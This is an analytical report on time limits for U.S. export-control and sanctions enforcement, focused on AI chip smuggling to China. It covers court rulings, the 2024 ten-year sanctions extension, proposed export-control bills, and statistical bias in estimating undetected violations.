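|---|---|---|
| Last alleged violation | 1 Aug 1978 | 21 Sep 1978 |
| Agency proceedings began | 19 Nov 1979 | 2 Jul 1981 |
| Final penalty | $81,300 on 14 Mar 1983 | $5,000 on 10 Aug 1984 |
| Deadline to sue, counted from the violation | 1 Aug 1983 | 21 Sep 1983 |
| Government sued | 26 Jan 1984 | 31 Dec 1985 |
| Deadline to sue, counted from the penalty | 14 Mar 1988 | 10 Aug 1989 |

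In *United States v. Core Laboratories, Inc*, Gee (1985) held for the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, that the time limit runs from the violation. He relied on a long line of older cases and on a 1965 Senate report that described the limit the same way. He also argued that the government largely controls the pace of its own proceedings, so an agency could extend its deadline by being slow if the limit started only when the proceedings ended. The limit also kept running during the proceedings, though Gee left the trial court free to pause it if Core had improperly stalled.

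Selya (1987), writing for the First Circuit, which includes Massachusetts, counted the time limit from the imposition of the penalty in *United States v. Meyer*. Robert Meyer was a lawyer who had allegedly supplied boycott information while trying to register three trademarks in Saudi Arabia for a client. Under the Fifth Circuit's rule, the time to sue him would have run out more than ten months before the Commerce Department made its final decision, and the government had no right to sue until then. Selya thought Congress could not have intended a deadline that expired before anyone could meet it. He also worried that defendants would drag out their hearings until the time ran out.

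The courts agreed that the agency must bring its own case within five years of the violation, but differed on how much a slow agency can do afterwards. Under *Core*, the agency must find the violation, investigate, file charges, hold any hearing, set the penalty and sue to collect it within those five years. BIS's rules call for a decision within a year of the company's answer to the charges, though a judge can extend that. An agency that files charges at the end of the fourth year could easily win its case and then be unable to collect the penalty.

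Under *Meyer*, BIS can file charges on the last day of the fifth year, take a year to decide the case, and then wait up to five more years to sue, so a lawsuit filed 11 years after the violation would be in time. Selya saw little risk that agencies would abuse this, because delay weakens their own evidence. Weaker evidence was a particular problem under the old export act, because the court hearing the collection suit had to decide liability afresh and the government would have to prove its case again years later.

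*Meyer*'s reading has largely prevailed. The Justice Department called it "better reasoned" in a 2001 Supreme Court filing, *Brief for the Respondent in Opposition* (Olson, Schiffer and colleagues). The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, took the same side in an energy-trading case, *FERC v. Vitol Inc*, and Miller (2023) knew of no appeals court except the Fifth Circuit that had disagreed. *Core* could still be a problem for BIS in Texas, but it interpreted a statute that ECRA has since replaced for AI chips, and the Fifth Circuit might read ECRA differently. The dispute makes no difference when a company settles and pays, as most of the companies in the BIS sample did.

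### What stops or lengthens the clock

Under BIS regulations, the five-year time limit stops running when BIS files a charging letter with the administrative law judge. A *proposed* charging letter does not have this effect, so the time limit keeps running during early settlement talks. That could explain the timing of the three SMIC settlements.

If talks need more time, the company can sign a tolling agreement, which is a promise not to count the extra time towards the limit. In the *Vitol* case, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) accused an energy trader of manipulating the California power market on two days in October 2013. FERC investigated for three years and sent its preliminary findings in December 2016, and in June 2017 the trader agreed to add a year to the limit. FERC issued its formal notice in July 2019, more than eight months after the original deadline but within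 the extended one. Several parties in the OFAC sample, including Nasdaq, signed similar agreements. A company can also waive the time-limit defence in the settlement itself, as Applied Materials did.

**Evidence abroad.** Prosecutors who have asked a foreign government for evidence can ask a court to suspend the time limit for criminal charges while they wait. The U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* requires them to apply before the indictment and to show that the evidence is probably in that country. Suspensions can total no more than three years, and they can add no more than six months if every foreign authority finishes responding before the ordinary deadline (Second Circuit, 2012).

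Suppose smugglers ship servers through Malaysia in January 2024 and prosecutors ask Malaysia for evidence. The ordinary deadline for charges is January 2029. If Malaysia gives its final answer in 2028, prosecutors have until July 2029 at the latest, but if the answer comes after the ordinary deadline, they could have until January 2032. BIS gets no such extension for a civil case over the same shipment. Steptoe reports concerns that prosecutors use these requests to extend the deadline. A leaked memorandum from the Justice Department's inspector general alleged that they had applied for extensions even when they had little need for foreign evidence.

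No criminal time limit protects a person "fleeing from justice". This exception would clearly cover a suspect who leaves Los Angeles to avoid arrest, but a reseller who has always lived in Singapore could argue that he has not fled.

**Conspiracy.** Where the law requires at least one act to further a conspiracy, the time limit runs from the last such act, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statute of Limitations for Conspiracy*. In *United States v. Ely*, the Fifth Circuit held that a 1996 indictment was in time where the last act dated from 1992, even though an earlier one dated from 1989.

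This rule can explain the longest lag in the BIS sample. Cadence's conspiracy continued until April 2021, so a criminal charge in July 2025 could be in time without any waiver. Smuggling schemes often involve several people and many shipments, so prosecutors may be able to use the oldest invoices long after the deadline for charging those sales separately.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statute of Limitations for Continuing Offenses* warns that courts are reluctant to find that a single crime continues after it is complete. In the *3M* case, the D.C. Circuit expressed "considerable doubt" about an EPA judge's suggestion that every day without the required notice was a new violation. BIS therefore should not assume that an illegal export can be punished for as long as the chip remains in China, although any new violation involving the same chip would have its own time limit.

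### Graco's late settlement

Graco, a Minnesota pump maker, settled with the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) after the five-year limit had passed for every violation. BIS's *Order Relating to Graco Inc* (2007) lists 15 violations between 17 April 2001 and 20 February 2002. Graco had sold pumps to India without a licence, and had supplied distributors who sent other pumps on to Saudi Arabia and Taiwan. On 22 June 2007 it agreed to pay $97,000, four months after the limit expired for the last violation and 14 months after it expired for the first.

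Export Law Blog's *Statutes of Limitations Easily Circumvented by BIS* dates the first violation to 1999, but the order does not. That year, Graco's general counsel wrote two memos about the pumps, and the agency ruled on the pumps' classification. BIS used those documents to show that Graco knew the Indian sales needed a licence. The older memo was written almost two years before the first of those sales and nearly eight years before the settlement.

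The blog argues that Graco paid to avoid losing its export privileges, a sanction it says the government can impose at any time. The order did provide for a one-year ban if Graco failed to pay. But section 2462 covers penalties "pecuniary or otherwise", so Graco could have argued that a ban was a penalty too, and so also came too late.

A reader of the blog offered a simpler explanation, that Graco had waived the limit to keep negotiating and avoid a formal charging letter. The blogger doubted this because the talks would have had to begin by 2004, five years after the supposed 1999 violations. With the correct violation dates, the talks needed to begin only by April 2006. The draft charging letter is consistent with that timing. It cites an August 2005 presidential notice as the latest in an annual series, so BIS probably wrote the letter within the following year, when at least the later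 violations were less than five years old. The waiver is a good guess, but the published documents mention no tolling agreement that would confirm it.

A company may sensibly waive a time-limit defence that could later win, because the limit has usually not expired when BIS asks. If the company refuses, BIS can file charges the next day over everything still within the limit. Since June 2022 charging letters have been public before the case ends, so refusing can also bring bad publicity. Agreeing gives the company time to investigate, argue for a smaller fine and earn credit for cooperating. Graco had little at stake anyway, since the maximum fine was $11,000 per violation, or $165,000 in all. The settlement ended BIS's case over those transactions.

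A settlement date later than the limit is therefore poor evidence that an agency ignored the limit. Showing that it did requires knowing when the agency formally started the case and whether the company had agreed to extra time. Published settlements often omit the latter.

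## The 2024 extension from five to ten years, and the five-year limit it left in place

Until April 2024, the government had five years to begin a case over a sanctions or export-control violation. It now has ten years for most sanctions violations but still five for most export-control violations, including the usual ways of smuggling AI chips into China. A single shipment can therefore be too old for BIS to penalise while OFAC still has years to act.

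### What Congress changed

President Biden signed the ten-year limit into law on 24 April 2024, as section 3111 of the 21st Century Peace through Strength Act. The change attracted little attention. Mosman, Mortlock and colleagues (2024) point out in *Extended Statute of Limitations for Sanctions and Export Controls* that the same bill contained $95 billion of foreign aid and the forced sale of TikTok.

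Section 3111 amended IEEPA and the Trading with the Enemy Act, the older law behind the sanctions on Cuba. According to the text in *Ten-Year Statute of Limitations for Violations of Sanctions*, the government must begin a civil case "within 10 years after the latest date of the violation". Prosecutors have the same ten years to obtain an indictment or file an information.

The words "latest date" could matter when a violation lasts for months. Suppose a cloud company gives a sanctioned customer continuous access to its chips from January 2025 to December 2026. If that is one violation, OFAC has until December 2036 to penalise all of it. If each month's service is a separate violation, OFAC has only until January 2035 to penalise the first.

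OFAC can meet the civil deadline without going to court, because issuing a pre-penalty notice or a finding of violation counts as beginning the case. A subpoena probably doesn't count, since it only gathers facts. OFAC sends pre-penalty notices privately, so outsiders often can't tell from a settlement whether the agency began the case in time.

### Which old violations OFAC can still penalise

Three months after the law changed, OFAC's *Guidance on Extension of Statute of Limitations* (2024) explained how the agency would treat earlier conduct. The ten-year limit applies to every violation for which the five-year limit had not expired by 24 April 2024. OFAC can therefore penalise violations that occurred or continued after 24 April 2019. It cannot penalise older ones unless something such as a tolling agreement had extended the five-year limit.

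As of December 2026, OFAC can pursue violations up to about seven years and seven months old. That limit grows by a day every day until it reaches the full ten years in April 2029. From then on, the oldest violations will become too old to pursue each day, as they did before the change. The table does not account for waivers or tolling agreements.

| Date | Oldest sanctions violation still within the limit | How far back that is | Oldest export-control violation still within the limit |
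|---|---|---|---|
| 23 April 2024 | April 2019 | 5 years | April 2019 |
| December 2026 | April 2019 | 7 years 7 months | December 2021 |
| April 2029 | April 2019 | 10 years | April 2024 |
| April 2034 | April 2024 | 10 years | April 2029 |

The new limit does not explain the longest lags in the OFAC sample. OFAC resolved 20 of the 21 cases after the law changed, and in at least ten of those the first violation predated the April 2019 cut-off. To penalise violations that old, OFAC must have relied on something else, such as a tolling agreement or a pre-penalty notice sent in time. In the ShapeShift and Exodus cases, even the last violation was too old for the new limit to apply, so both companies may have signed tolling agreements that were never made public.

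The cut-off could explain why OFAC's count of violations by the individual with business in Iran starts only in June 2019, less than ten weeks later. Rice Lake's first counted sale was also in June 2019, but that may be a coincidence, because the company made few such sales.

### Whether the longer limit can cover earlier conduct

OFAC's guidance is its own reading of the law, and a company could challenge it. Section 3111 does not mention violations from before April 2024. Faegre Drinker's *New (and Extended) Statute of Limitations for Many Sanctions Violations* (2024) predicts challenges based on *Landgraf v. USI Film Products*, a 1994 Supreme Court decision.

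Courts presume that a new law does not increase anyone's liability for past conduct unless Congress clearly says so. The Supreme Court applied this presumption in the case of Barbara Landgraf, who had sued her former employer over sexual harassment. While her appeal was pending, Congress passed a law that let victims of such harassment claim damages, but the Court refused to apply it to harassment that had already happened. A company that sold servers to a sanctioned buyer in May 2019 could similarly argue that its liability was due to end in May 2024, and that Congress never clearly chose to extend it.

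OFAC can reply that section 3111 changed only how long the government had to act, not what was illegal in 2019 or the size of the fine. *Landgraf* itself allows courts to apply many new procedural rules to old conduct. The company's five years had not run out on 24 April 2024, so the new law did not take a defence away from it. The section's wording also helps OFAC, because it governs when a case may begin and makes no exception for older violations. Mosman and colleagues expect the longer limit to cover claims that had not expired by that day. That seems the better reading, although a company could still dispute it because the law does not expressly mention older violations.

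The Constitution sets a firmer boundary for crimes. In *Stogner v. California* (2003), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that reviving a prosecution after its time limit has expired violates the ban on ex post facto laws, which punish people retrospectively. California had used a law allowing such revivals to charge a man in 1998 with child abuse committed between 1955 and 1973. The majority said its decision did not affect extensions of limits that had not yet expired.

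Prosecutors therefore cannot use section 3111 to charge a sanctions crime from March 2019 whose limit expired in March 2024. They can probably use it for a crime from May 2019. But *Stogner* covers only the constitutional question, so a defendant could still use *Landgraf* to argue that Congress did not intend the change to cover earlier crimes.

The dispute matters only when the government begins a case more than five years after a violation committed before 24 April 2024. The ten-year limit for the last of these violations will run out in April 2034. Until then, a company facing a fine for old conduct has another argument to use in settlement talks. Most companies settle, so courts may have few chances to rule on the dispute.

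### Ten years of sanctions records

OFAC also doubled how long companies must keep records of transactions that its sanctions rules cover. It published the change in September 2024, and the ten-year requirement took effect on 12 March 2025. Nine days later, OFAC's *Reporting, Procedures and Penalties Regulations* (2025) finalized the rule unchanged.

The ten-year record-keeping rule took effect almost 11 months after the longer limit. In the meantime, a company could lawfully delete a five-year-old record even though OFAC could still penalise the transaction for another five years. Faegre Drinker advised companies in July 2024 to keep records back to 24 April 2019, but a company that waited for the rule may have deleted some records of transactions between late April 2019 and early March 2020.

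OFAC received three relevant comments. One supported the longer period but asked for guidance on how widely the rule applied. Another asked for more time to buy storage and adjust record-keeping systems. OFAC replied that companies had known about the new limit since April 2024 and had already had six months to prepare for the rule.

The third comment raised a conflict with a European directive against money laundering. According to the commenter, the directive makes financial institutions delete transaction records after five years, counted from the end of the business relationship for a regular client and from the transaction for an occasional one. A European bank that handled a single payment could therefore have to delete the record halfway through the American retention period.

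OFAC acknowledged a "potential tension" but created no exemption. It pointed instead to General Factor K in its enforcement guidelines, a catch-all that lets it consider other circumstances when assessing a violation. Barnes & Thornburg's *OFAC Final Rule Extends Recordkeeping Requirements to 10 Years* (2025) takes this to mean that a shorter European period would not excuse a company from complying. OFAC can still be lenient, but a bank that cannot comply with both laws must choose which to break without knowing how OFAC will respond.

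### Why most AI chip cases still have five years

Congress did not amend ECRA, which has no time limit of its own, so the general five-year limits still apply to civil and criminal cases under it. The five-year criminal limit also applies to smuggling and ordinary conspiracy, which prosecutors often charge alongside export violations.

The limit depends on which law the conduct broke, so two sales of the same chip can have different deadlines. The four scenarios below all involve conduct in March 2027.

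| Scenario | Law broken | Deadline to begin a case |
|---|---|---|
| A distributor ships controlled Nvidia chips to an unlisted company in China without a BIS licence | ECRA | March 2032 |
| An exporter sends chips without a licence to a data centre in Japan, knowing that it will supply a significant volume of computing to Chinese companies | ECRA | March 2032 |
| A cloud company in Texas rents computing time to a bank on OFAC's sanctions list | IEEPA | March 2037 |
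| A distributor ships controlled chips to a Chinese company on OFAC's sanctions list, with no licence from either agency | Both | March 2032 for the export violation, March 2037 for the sanctions violation |

The Japanese data centre would fall under the remote-access rule that took effect in November 2026. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those online retailers and social media companies use, so investigators might have to show what the Chinese customers were running as well as how much computing they bought. They would have five years to begin a case. The Texas company has exported nothing, but it has provided a service to a sanctioned bank, so OFAC has ten years.

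When one shipment breaks both laws, BIS can no longer bring its own case for a fine after five years, but for another five years OFAC can still fine the distributor and prosecutors can still charge the sanctions violation. A conviction would also allow BIS to deny the distributor its export privileges.

The buyer's ownership can also change the deadline. OFAC's sanctions cover any company in which listed parties together own at least half, even if the company isn't on the list. Suppose investigators discover in 2033 that a sanctioned firm owned 60% of the unlisted Chinese buyer in the first scenario. BIS's deadline would have passed, but OFAC would have four years left.

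Few chip cases are likely to get the longer limit. None of the seven companies in the BIS sample appears in the OFAC sample, and six of the seven cases involved buyers or processors on BIS's Entity List. A sale to a company that is only on that list gets the five-year limit, even if the company is important to China's chip industry.

Mosman et al. and Faegre Drinker both note that some parts of the export regulations rest on IEEPA. Violations of those parts could have the ten-year limit, but Faegre Drinker wrote in July 2024 that BIS had not officially commented on the question. The ten-year limit probably does not apply to violations of the AI chip controls, because those controls rest on ECRA.

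### Attempts to extend the export-control limit

In March 2025 a Commerce Department official told BIS's annual conference that "there have been some discussions" within the agency about a longer limit. Export Compliance Daily's *Official* reports that the speaker did not say how far those discussions had gone. BIS cannot make the change alone because a statute sets the five-year limit.

The official also urged exporters to disclose old violations, saying that most companies that do so receive only a warning letter. The five-year limit weakens this incentive, because a company that finds a four-year-old violation may escape a penalty altogether by staying silent for one more year. Under a ten-year limit, it would have to stay silent for six more years.

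On 6 April 2026, Representatives Ryan Mackenzie, a Republican, and Joaquin Castro, a Democrat, introduced a bill to amend ECRA. The U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 8202* (2026) would give the government ten years to begin a civil or criminal case, and issuing a charging letter would count as beginning a civil one. According to CongressDocket's *H.R. 8202* (2026), the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 44–0 on 22 April.

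Unlike section 3111, the bill omits the word "latest" from its civil limit, which runs from "the date of the violation". Its criminal limit includes the word. The omission would seldom matter for chip shipments, since each shipment is normally a separate violation with its own date. But a company accused of one long civil violation might use it to argue that the limit started running on the first day.

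Mackenzie also proposed adding the same text to the House's annual defence bill in an amendment dated 16 June, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). The House passed its version of the bill by 216 votes to 212 in July, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NDAA advances on party lines with nuclear amendments attached* (2026). On 7 August, Senators Husted and Warner introduced a matching bill, S. 5380, the U.S. Senate's *To provide for a ten-year statute of limitations for export control violations* (2026). LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) lists it as referred to the Senate Banking Committee.

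Whether the final defence bill for fiscal 2027 includes the ten-year limit remains unconfirmed. The House Armed Services Committee released the bill on 8 December 2026, and Smith (2026), in *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*, puts its length at 4,110 pages. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) also covers diplomacy, forests and water projects, so an export-control provision would fit in it. Congress had not yet passed the bill when the committee released it, so the ECRA limit was still five years that day. Smith also reports that the Senate wanted to combine the defence bill with other legislation, which could change what becomes law.

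BIS first restricted AI chips in October 2022, so the five-year limit will start to run out for the oldest violations in October 2027. None of the three proposals addresses violations committed before enactment, but BIS would probably follow OFAC and apply a new limit to any violation whose old limit had not run out. If so, and if Congress acts before October 2027, BIS would have ten years to penalize every AI chip violation so far. After that date, BIS would lose the ability to penalize another month of old violations with each month of delay.

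### Whether export controls need ten years

The sponsors argue mainly that smuggling has become harder to unravel. *Mackenzie, Castro Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Strengthen Export Control Enforcement* (Office of Congressman Ryan Mackenzie, 2026) describes schemes that run for years through shell companies and complex networks, and argues that the current limit can stop investigators from uncovering them fully. It gives no example of a case that BIS lost this way and no estimate of how many there are.

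The cases in the BIS sample offer some support. BIS settled the three SMIC cases just before the time limit on their oldest completed transactions would have run out. Cadence's oldest sales were about six years old when BIS subpoenaed the company, so a ten-year limit would have left roughly four years to bring charges over them. Bosch apparently found its violations when the earliest were four years old. If Bosch had refused to cooperate, BIS would have had about a year to investigate and bring charges over those sales.

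Prosecutors filed charges in all six smuggling cases within about three years of the start of the alleged scheme, so they did not need a longer limit. But the controls are too new for slower cases to have appeared.

Another, simpler argument is consistency. The government has ten years to act if a distributor sells chips to a sanctioned Chinese company, but five if it sells the same chips to an unsanctioned company that trains models for the Chinese military. The second sale could easily do more harm, and the seller may have hidden it just as carefully.

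Opponents of extending the export-control limit can point to the cost for companies that have done nothing wrong. Mosman and colleagues expect the sanctions change to make buyers, investors and lenders examine a much longer period before agreeing to a deal. Vinson & Elkins' *Not So Fast* warns of wider liability and more complicated transactions. An extension for export controls would add to those costs, though less for companies that already keep ten years of records for OFAC.

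More time does not always lead to more investigation. Rice Lake reported itself but did not settle until almost five years after it first received a tip. A company in that position has to keep its lawyers engaged and warn prospective buyers about a possible fine, while its witnesses forget what happened. A five-year limit puts pressure on an agency to finish or ask for a tolling agreement. With ten years, an agency would need to ask less often, and companies would have fewer chances to earn credit by agreeing.

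The proposals also go further than the sponsors' main argument supports. Shell companies and false papers may justify giving investigators more time, but the ten years would also apply to a company that, like Exyte, misunderstood a rule and reported itself. Congress could reserve the longer period for wilful violations, or for cases where the company hid what it had done. That would meet most of the sponsors' concern while burdening honest companies less, but BIS would have to prove intent or concealment before it could penalise a violation more than five years old.

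The effect of a longer limit would also depend on companies keeping the evidence. The three proposals would not change BIS's record-keeping rules, which generally require companies to keep export records for five years. Unless BIS lengthened that period, as OFAC did, a company could lawfully discard its invoices halfway through the new limit.

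## What enforcement cases cannot show: violations found late or never

Violations discovered after the limitation period expires seldom become cases. The published lags therefore come mostly from violations found in time, and are shorter on average than the lags of all violations. Statisticians call this right truncation. Seaman, Presanis and Jackson (2021), in *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic*, explain it with deaths from Covid-19. Suppose a researcher collects records of people who died by 5 April 2020. Anyone in the sample whose symptoms began on 20 March died within 16 days, and anyone whose symptoms began on 31 March died within five. People who fell ill on the same days but died after 5 April are missing, so the average time from symptoms to death is too short.

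A limitation period cuts off enforcement data in much the same way. The data are also cut off when a restriction is new. AI chip controls, for example, are too recent for anyone to have found a violation six years after it happened. A tolling agreement extends the limitation period, but a company usually signs one when an agency is already investigating. The agreement therefore lengthens the enforcement lag but does nothing for violations that are still hidden.

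### A worked example

This example assumes that discovery takes four years on average and that the agency brings a case over every violation discovered within the limit. It also assumes that lags follow an exponential distribution, so a hidden violation has the same chance of discovery every month, however old it is. Nobody has measured the true mean, and the few discovery dates in the OFAC sample come from truncated data.

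The chance that a violation is still hidden after *t* years is then e^(−t/4). With a five-year limit, that is e^(−1.25), or 0.287, so 29% of violations never become cases. Because the chance of discovery never changes, these violations stay hidden for another four years on average, or nine in all. The overall mean of four years has to be the weighted average of this group and the 71% found in time:

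4 = 0.713 × (mean lag of those found in time) + 0.287 × 9

Violations found in time have a mean lag of about 2.0 years, half the true mean. With a ten-year limit, only 8% of violations stay hidden past it, and the same calculation gives an observed mean of 3.1 years.

The controls on AI chips were about 4.15 years old at the start of December 2026. If violations have occurred at a steady rate since the controls began, a one-year-old violation has a 22% chance of having come to light and a four-year-old one has a 63% chance. Investigators would have found 38% of all violations so far. The observed lags would also be short, averaging about 1.2 years, because a three-year lag can appear only among violations from the first 14 months, while a three-month lag can appear among nearly all of them.

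The results depend heavily on the assumed mean:

| True mean lag | Observed mean, five-year limit | Never seen | Observed mean, ten-year limit | Never seen | Observed mean, 4.15-year-old regime | Found so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.6 | 8% | 1.9 | 1% | 1.0 | 58% |
| 4 years | 2.0 | 29% | 3.1 | 8% | 1.2 | 38% |
| 8 years | 2.2 | 54% | 4.0 | 29% | 1.3 | 22% |

If the true mean time to discovery is eight years rather than two, the observed mean in the young regime is only about four months longer, but the share of violations found falls from 58% to 22%. The observed mean stays below 2.5 years under a five-year limit, and below 1.4 years in the young regime, no matter how slow discovery is. The short lags in the six chip prosecutions are therefore compatible with both fast and very slow discovery.

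Two of the simplifications make the estimates too favourable. Agencies need time to investigate. If BIS takes a year to prepare a charging letter, it has to discover the violation within four years, and the share it misses rises from 29% to 37%. Violations may also have become more common as chip sales grew. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* notes that right truncation distorts delay estimates most when an epidemic is growing, because many recently infected people have long delays that nobody has observed yet. If chip violations rose steadily from zero in October 2022, investigators would have found only 27% by now, and the mean delay among those found would be 0.9 years.

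In the young regime, though, the five-year limit has not expired for any of the missing violations, so BIS can still act on them if it finds them soon enough.

### Why a better model does not solve the problem

Fitting a curve to the published lags can fail to recover the true distribution because, as Seaman and colleagues show, right-truncated data contain no information about what share of lags exceeds the longest one that could have appeared in the data.

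If every violation eventually came to light, after two years on average, then under a five-year limit the cases would have a mean lag of 1.6 years and 8% of violations would escape. If this were true of only half of all violations, and the other half were committed by careful smugglers who are never caught, the published cases would have the same lags, but 54% of violations would escape. Even a curve that fits the cases perfectly cannot distinguish between these two situations. Seaman and colleagues give a similar warning about Covid-19, where a minority of patients might survive for a long time on ventilators and be missing from the early data.

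### Old violations left out of published cases

The limit can also shorten the recorded history of a case that becomes public. In 1995 Emigrant Bank, in New York, opened a deposit account for two people living in Iran and kept it open for about 26 years. The bank's files included letters and tax forms with their Iranian address, but management recognised the problem only in June 2021, after a regulatory examination.

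OFAC (2023) counted 30 violations, the first on 30 June 2017, and referred to them as the transactions within the limitation period. It did not count a transfer that the account holders requested in June 2016, although it described the bank's reasons for approving that transfer as erroneous. Measured from the first counted violation, discovery took four years. Measured from the opening of the account, it took 26, though some of the early activity may have been legal, since banks may maintain such accounts and pay interest on them. (The case is not in the OFAC sample. Adding it would leave that sample's median enforcement lag at 7.2 years from the first violation.)

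Companies may also search for violations only as far back as the limitations period. In early 2019 Romania's central bank questioned a payment that First Bank, a Romanian bank with an American owner, had processed for timber shipped to Syria. According to Willkie (2021), First Bank then investigated its transactions from the preceding five years, so the review could not have found older violations.

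### Other distortions

Right truncation makes published lags too short, but measuring to the settlement date makes them too long as a measure of discovery, as in the Nasdaq case. The OFAC and BIS medians, if read as discovery lags, overstate how long the violations in those cases stayed hidden, and they exclude violations that never became cases.

Self-disclosure probably biases the sample in the opposite direction. A company that reports itself has a compliance department that looks for problems and managers willing to admit them. Companies that conceal violations have neither, and they enter the sample only if someone else exposes them. Their violations probably take longer to discover, so a sample with many self-disclosers will tend to make discovery look faster than it is.

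The effect of publication is harder to judge. According to National Law Review's *OFAC Enforcement Guidelines*, lack of evidence is one reason OFAC sends a cautionary letter instead of imposing a penalty. Evidence is lost over time, so old violations may be more likely to end this way, and leaving them out would shorten the published lags. But OFAC can also close small, quickly discovered matters without a penalty, and leaving those out would lengthen the published lags.

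OFAC's strategy has also changed so much that its cases from different years are hardly comparable. Its average fell from 90 actions a year to 20 after 2008. Early (2016) found that actions against companies peaked at 195 in 2004 and never exceeded 28 a year under Obama up to 2015. Actions against individuals, nearly all of them over Cuba, peaked in 2005 and then almost vanished. Americans probably didn't suddenly stop breaking the Cuba sanctions, and Early connects the decline to Bush and Obama's different views of those sanctions.

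*Going Fishing versus Hunting Whales* traces the change to a shift in the focus of American foreign policy from Cuba to Iran, which motivated a 2007 law that raised the maximum fine to $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction. Early and Preble calculate that the average fine on an American company rose from about $32,000 under Bush to $2.3 million under Obama. Foreign companies' share of enforcement actions grew from 4% to 20%, and then to 43% in 2017 and 2018.

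The number of corporate actions has remained low. There were seven in 2018, 26 in 2019 and between 16 and 20 in each of the next three years (Corporate Compliance Insights, 2023). In 2025, a single case, GVA Capital, accounted for $215 million of the $266 million in penalties (Carey, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026, *The State of OFAC Sanctions Enforcement in 2025-26*).

An agency that concentrates on a few large cases, many of them abroad, will probably publish cases with longer lags even if it discovers violations as quickly as before, because large foreign cases take more work. It may also leave more small violations unpunished. A study of lags since 2003 would need to separate these effects from any change in the speed of discovery, perhaps by comparing cases of similar size under the same sanctions programme.

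### How economists estimate undetected cartels

Research on price-fixing cartels has a similar problem, because researchers mostly see the cartels that authorities caught. Bryant and Eckard (1991), in *Price Fixing*, estimated that the chance of US authorities catching a conspiracy in a given year was at most 13–17%. They based the estimate on how long cartels lasted in 184 federal convictions from 1961 to 1988.

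Their method, as García-Verdugo, Merino and Martín (2019) explain in *Probability of cartel detection in Spain*, assumes that new cartels form at random and that each one then faces a constant chance of ending, so durations follow an exponential distribution. If most known cartels were short-lived, that chance must be high. A range of 13–17% a year corresponds to an average life of roughly six to eight years. The same approach gave about 13% for the European Union and 10.7% for Spain.

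Many later writers took these figures as the probability of detection. Harrington and Wei (2017) show in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us* that this is a mistake, one Harrington himself had made. A cartel can also end because its members cheat or fall out, and researchers can estimate only the combined chance of ending from durations. Suppose that chance is 15% a year. If detection accounts for all of it, the authorities eventually catch every cartel. If the chance of detection is 10%, a third of cartels escape, and if it is 5%, two-thirds do. These shares assume that a cartel that has just collapsed is as easy to detect as an active one. Durations are the same in all three cases, so they cannot show how many cartels escape.

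The durations may be less misleading. Cartels differ in how likely they are to collapse and to be detected, and these differences bias the average duration of discovered cartels in opposite directions. Unstable cartels often collapse before anyone notices them, which raises the average. Easily detected cartels are over-represented and have short lives, which lowers it. According to a summary of the result by García-Verdugo and colleagues, the average might be up to 10% too high or 15% too low.

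Another method comes from ecology. A biologist marks some animals, releases them and later checks how many of a new catch carry the mark. In a 2014 study described by García-Verdugo and colleagues, Ormosi treated companies the European Commission had caught in one cartel as the marked animals, and used those caught again to estimate the chance of detection. The estimates were mostly between 10% and 20% a year from 1985 to 2009. This too is an upper limit, because it is based on companies the Commission had already caught before.

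### How economists estimate undetected fraud

*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates the share of corporate fraud that goes undetected, using the aftermath of Enron's collapse. Enron, an energy company, collapsed in an accounting scandal in late 2001 and brought down its auditor, Arthur Andersen. Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reason to check the books carefully, and journalists and short sellers were also suspicious of these companies.

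The study compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large American companies. It counted frauds that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. It assumed that Andersen's clients had been no more fraudulent than other companies and that the extra scrutiny exposed all their fraud. Under those assumptions, the normal chance of detection is the exposure rate at other companies divided by the rate at former Andersen clients. If 1% of other companies and 3% of former Andersen clients were exposed, for example, ordinary scrutiny would catch one fraud in three.

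Estimates of the detection rate ranged from 29% for securities fraud that auditors uncovered to 52% for cases in which the SEC took action over accounting. The preferred estimate was 33%, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. If some fraud at the former Andersen clients stayed hidden despite the scrutiny, the true rate is lower. The two groups' similar rates of detected misconduct from 1998 to 2000 support the first assumption.

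The scrutiny might simply have exposed frauds that would have come out later anyway. If so, one would expect fewer discoveries at the former Andersen clients in later years, but Dyck and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups from 2004 to 2006. This result is reassuring but not decisive, because some of the counts are small (auditors uncovered only 21 of the frauds in the main comparison) and most of the "fraud" consists of allegations that companies settled.

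### What carries over to export controls and sanctions

The one-third figure does not apply to export-control and sanctions violations. Auditors, analysts and shareholders' lawyers examine large public companies, but not a shell company that buys servers for a smuggler. Smuggling does involve physical goods, customs declarations and international payments, which give investigators other ways to find it, and nobody knows which difference affects detection more.

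The warning from the cartel research does apply here. Violations in the OFAC and BIS samples typically lasted about two years, but that does not mean a violator has roughly a 50% chance of getting caught each year, because some violations end when a customer stops ordering or the chips become obsolete, and are never discovered. Counting repeat offenders would probably not help estimate that chance for chip smugglers either, since a smuggler can close one company and open another. It might work for large banks, since Early found that several had faced repeated OFAC actions by 2015.

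The most useful part of the Andersen study is its design, which relies on a group that suddenly receives much closer scrutiny for reasons unrelated to its own conduct. BIS could create such a group by choosing past chip shipments at random and tracing every chip in them. If it found diversion in 6% of these shipments, and ordinary enforcement had found it in only 2% of similar ones, the detection rate of ordinary enforcement would be at most one-third. Inspections prompted by suspicion, such as those at Megaspeed, cannot be used for this estimate because the inspected sites are not typical.

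### What OFAC's longer limit could reveal by 2029

OFAC's ten-year limit will gradually reveal lags of five to ten years, which the five-year limit hid. From April 2029, when OFAC can pursue violations up to ten years old, the share of newly discovered violations that are more than five years old will help indicate the true mean lag. In the worked example, that share would be 8% if the true mean is two years, 22% if it is four and 35% if it is eight. These shares differ far more clearly than the observed means under a five-year limit.

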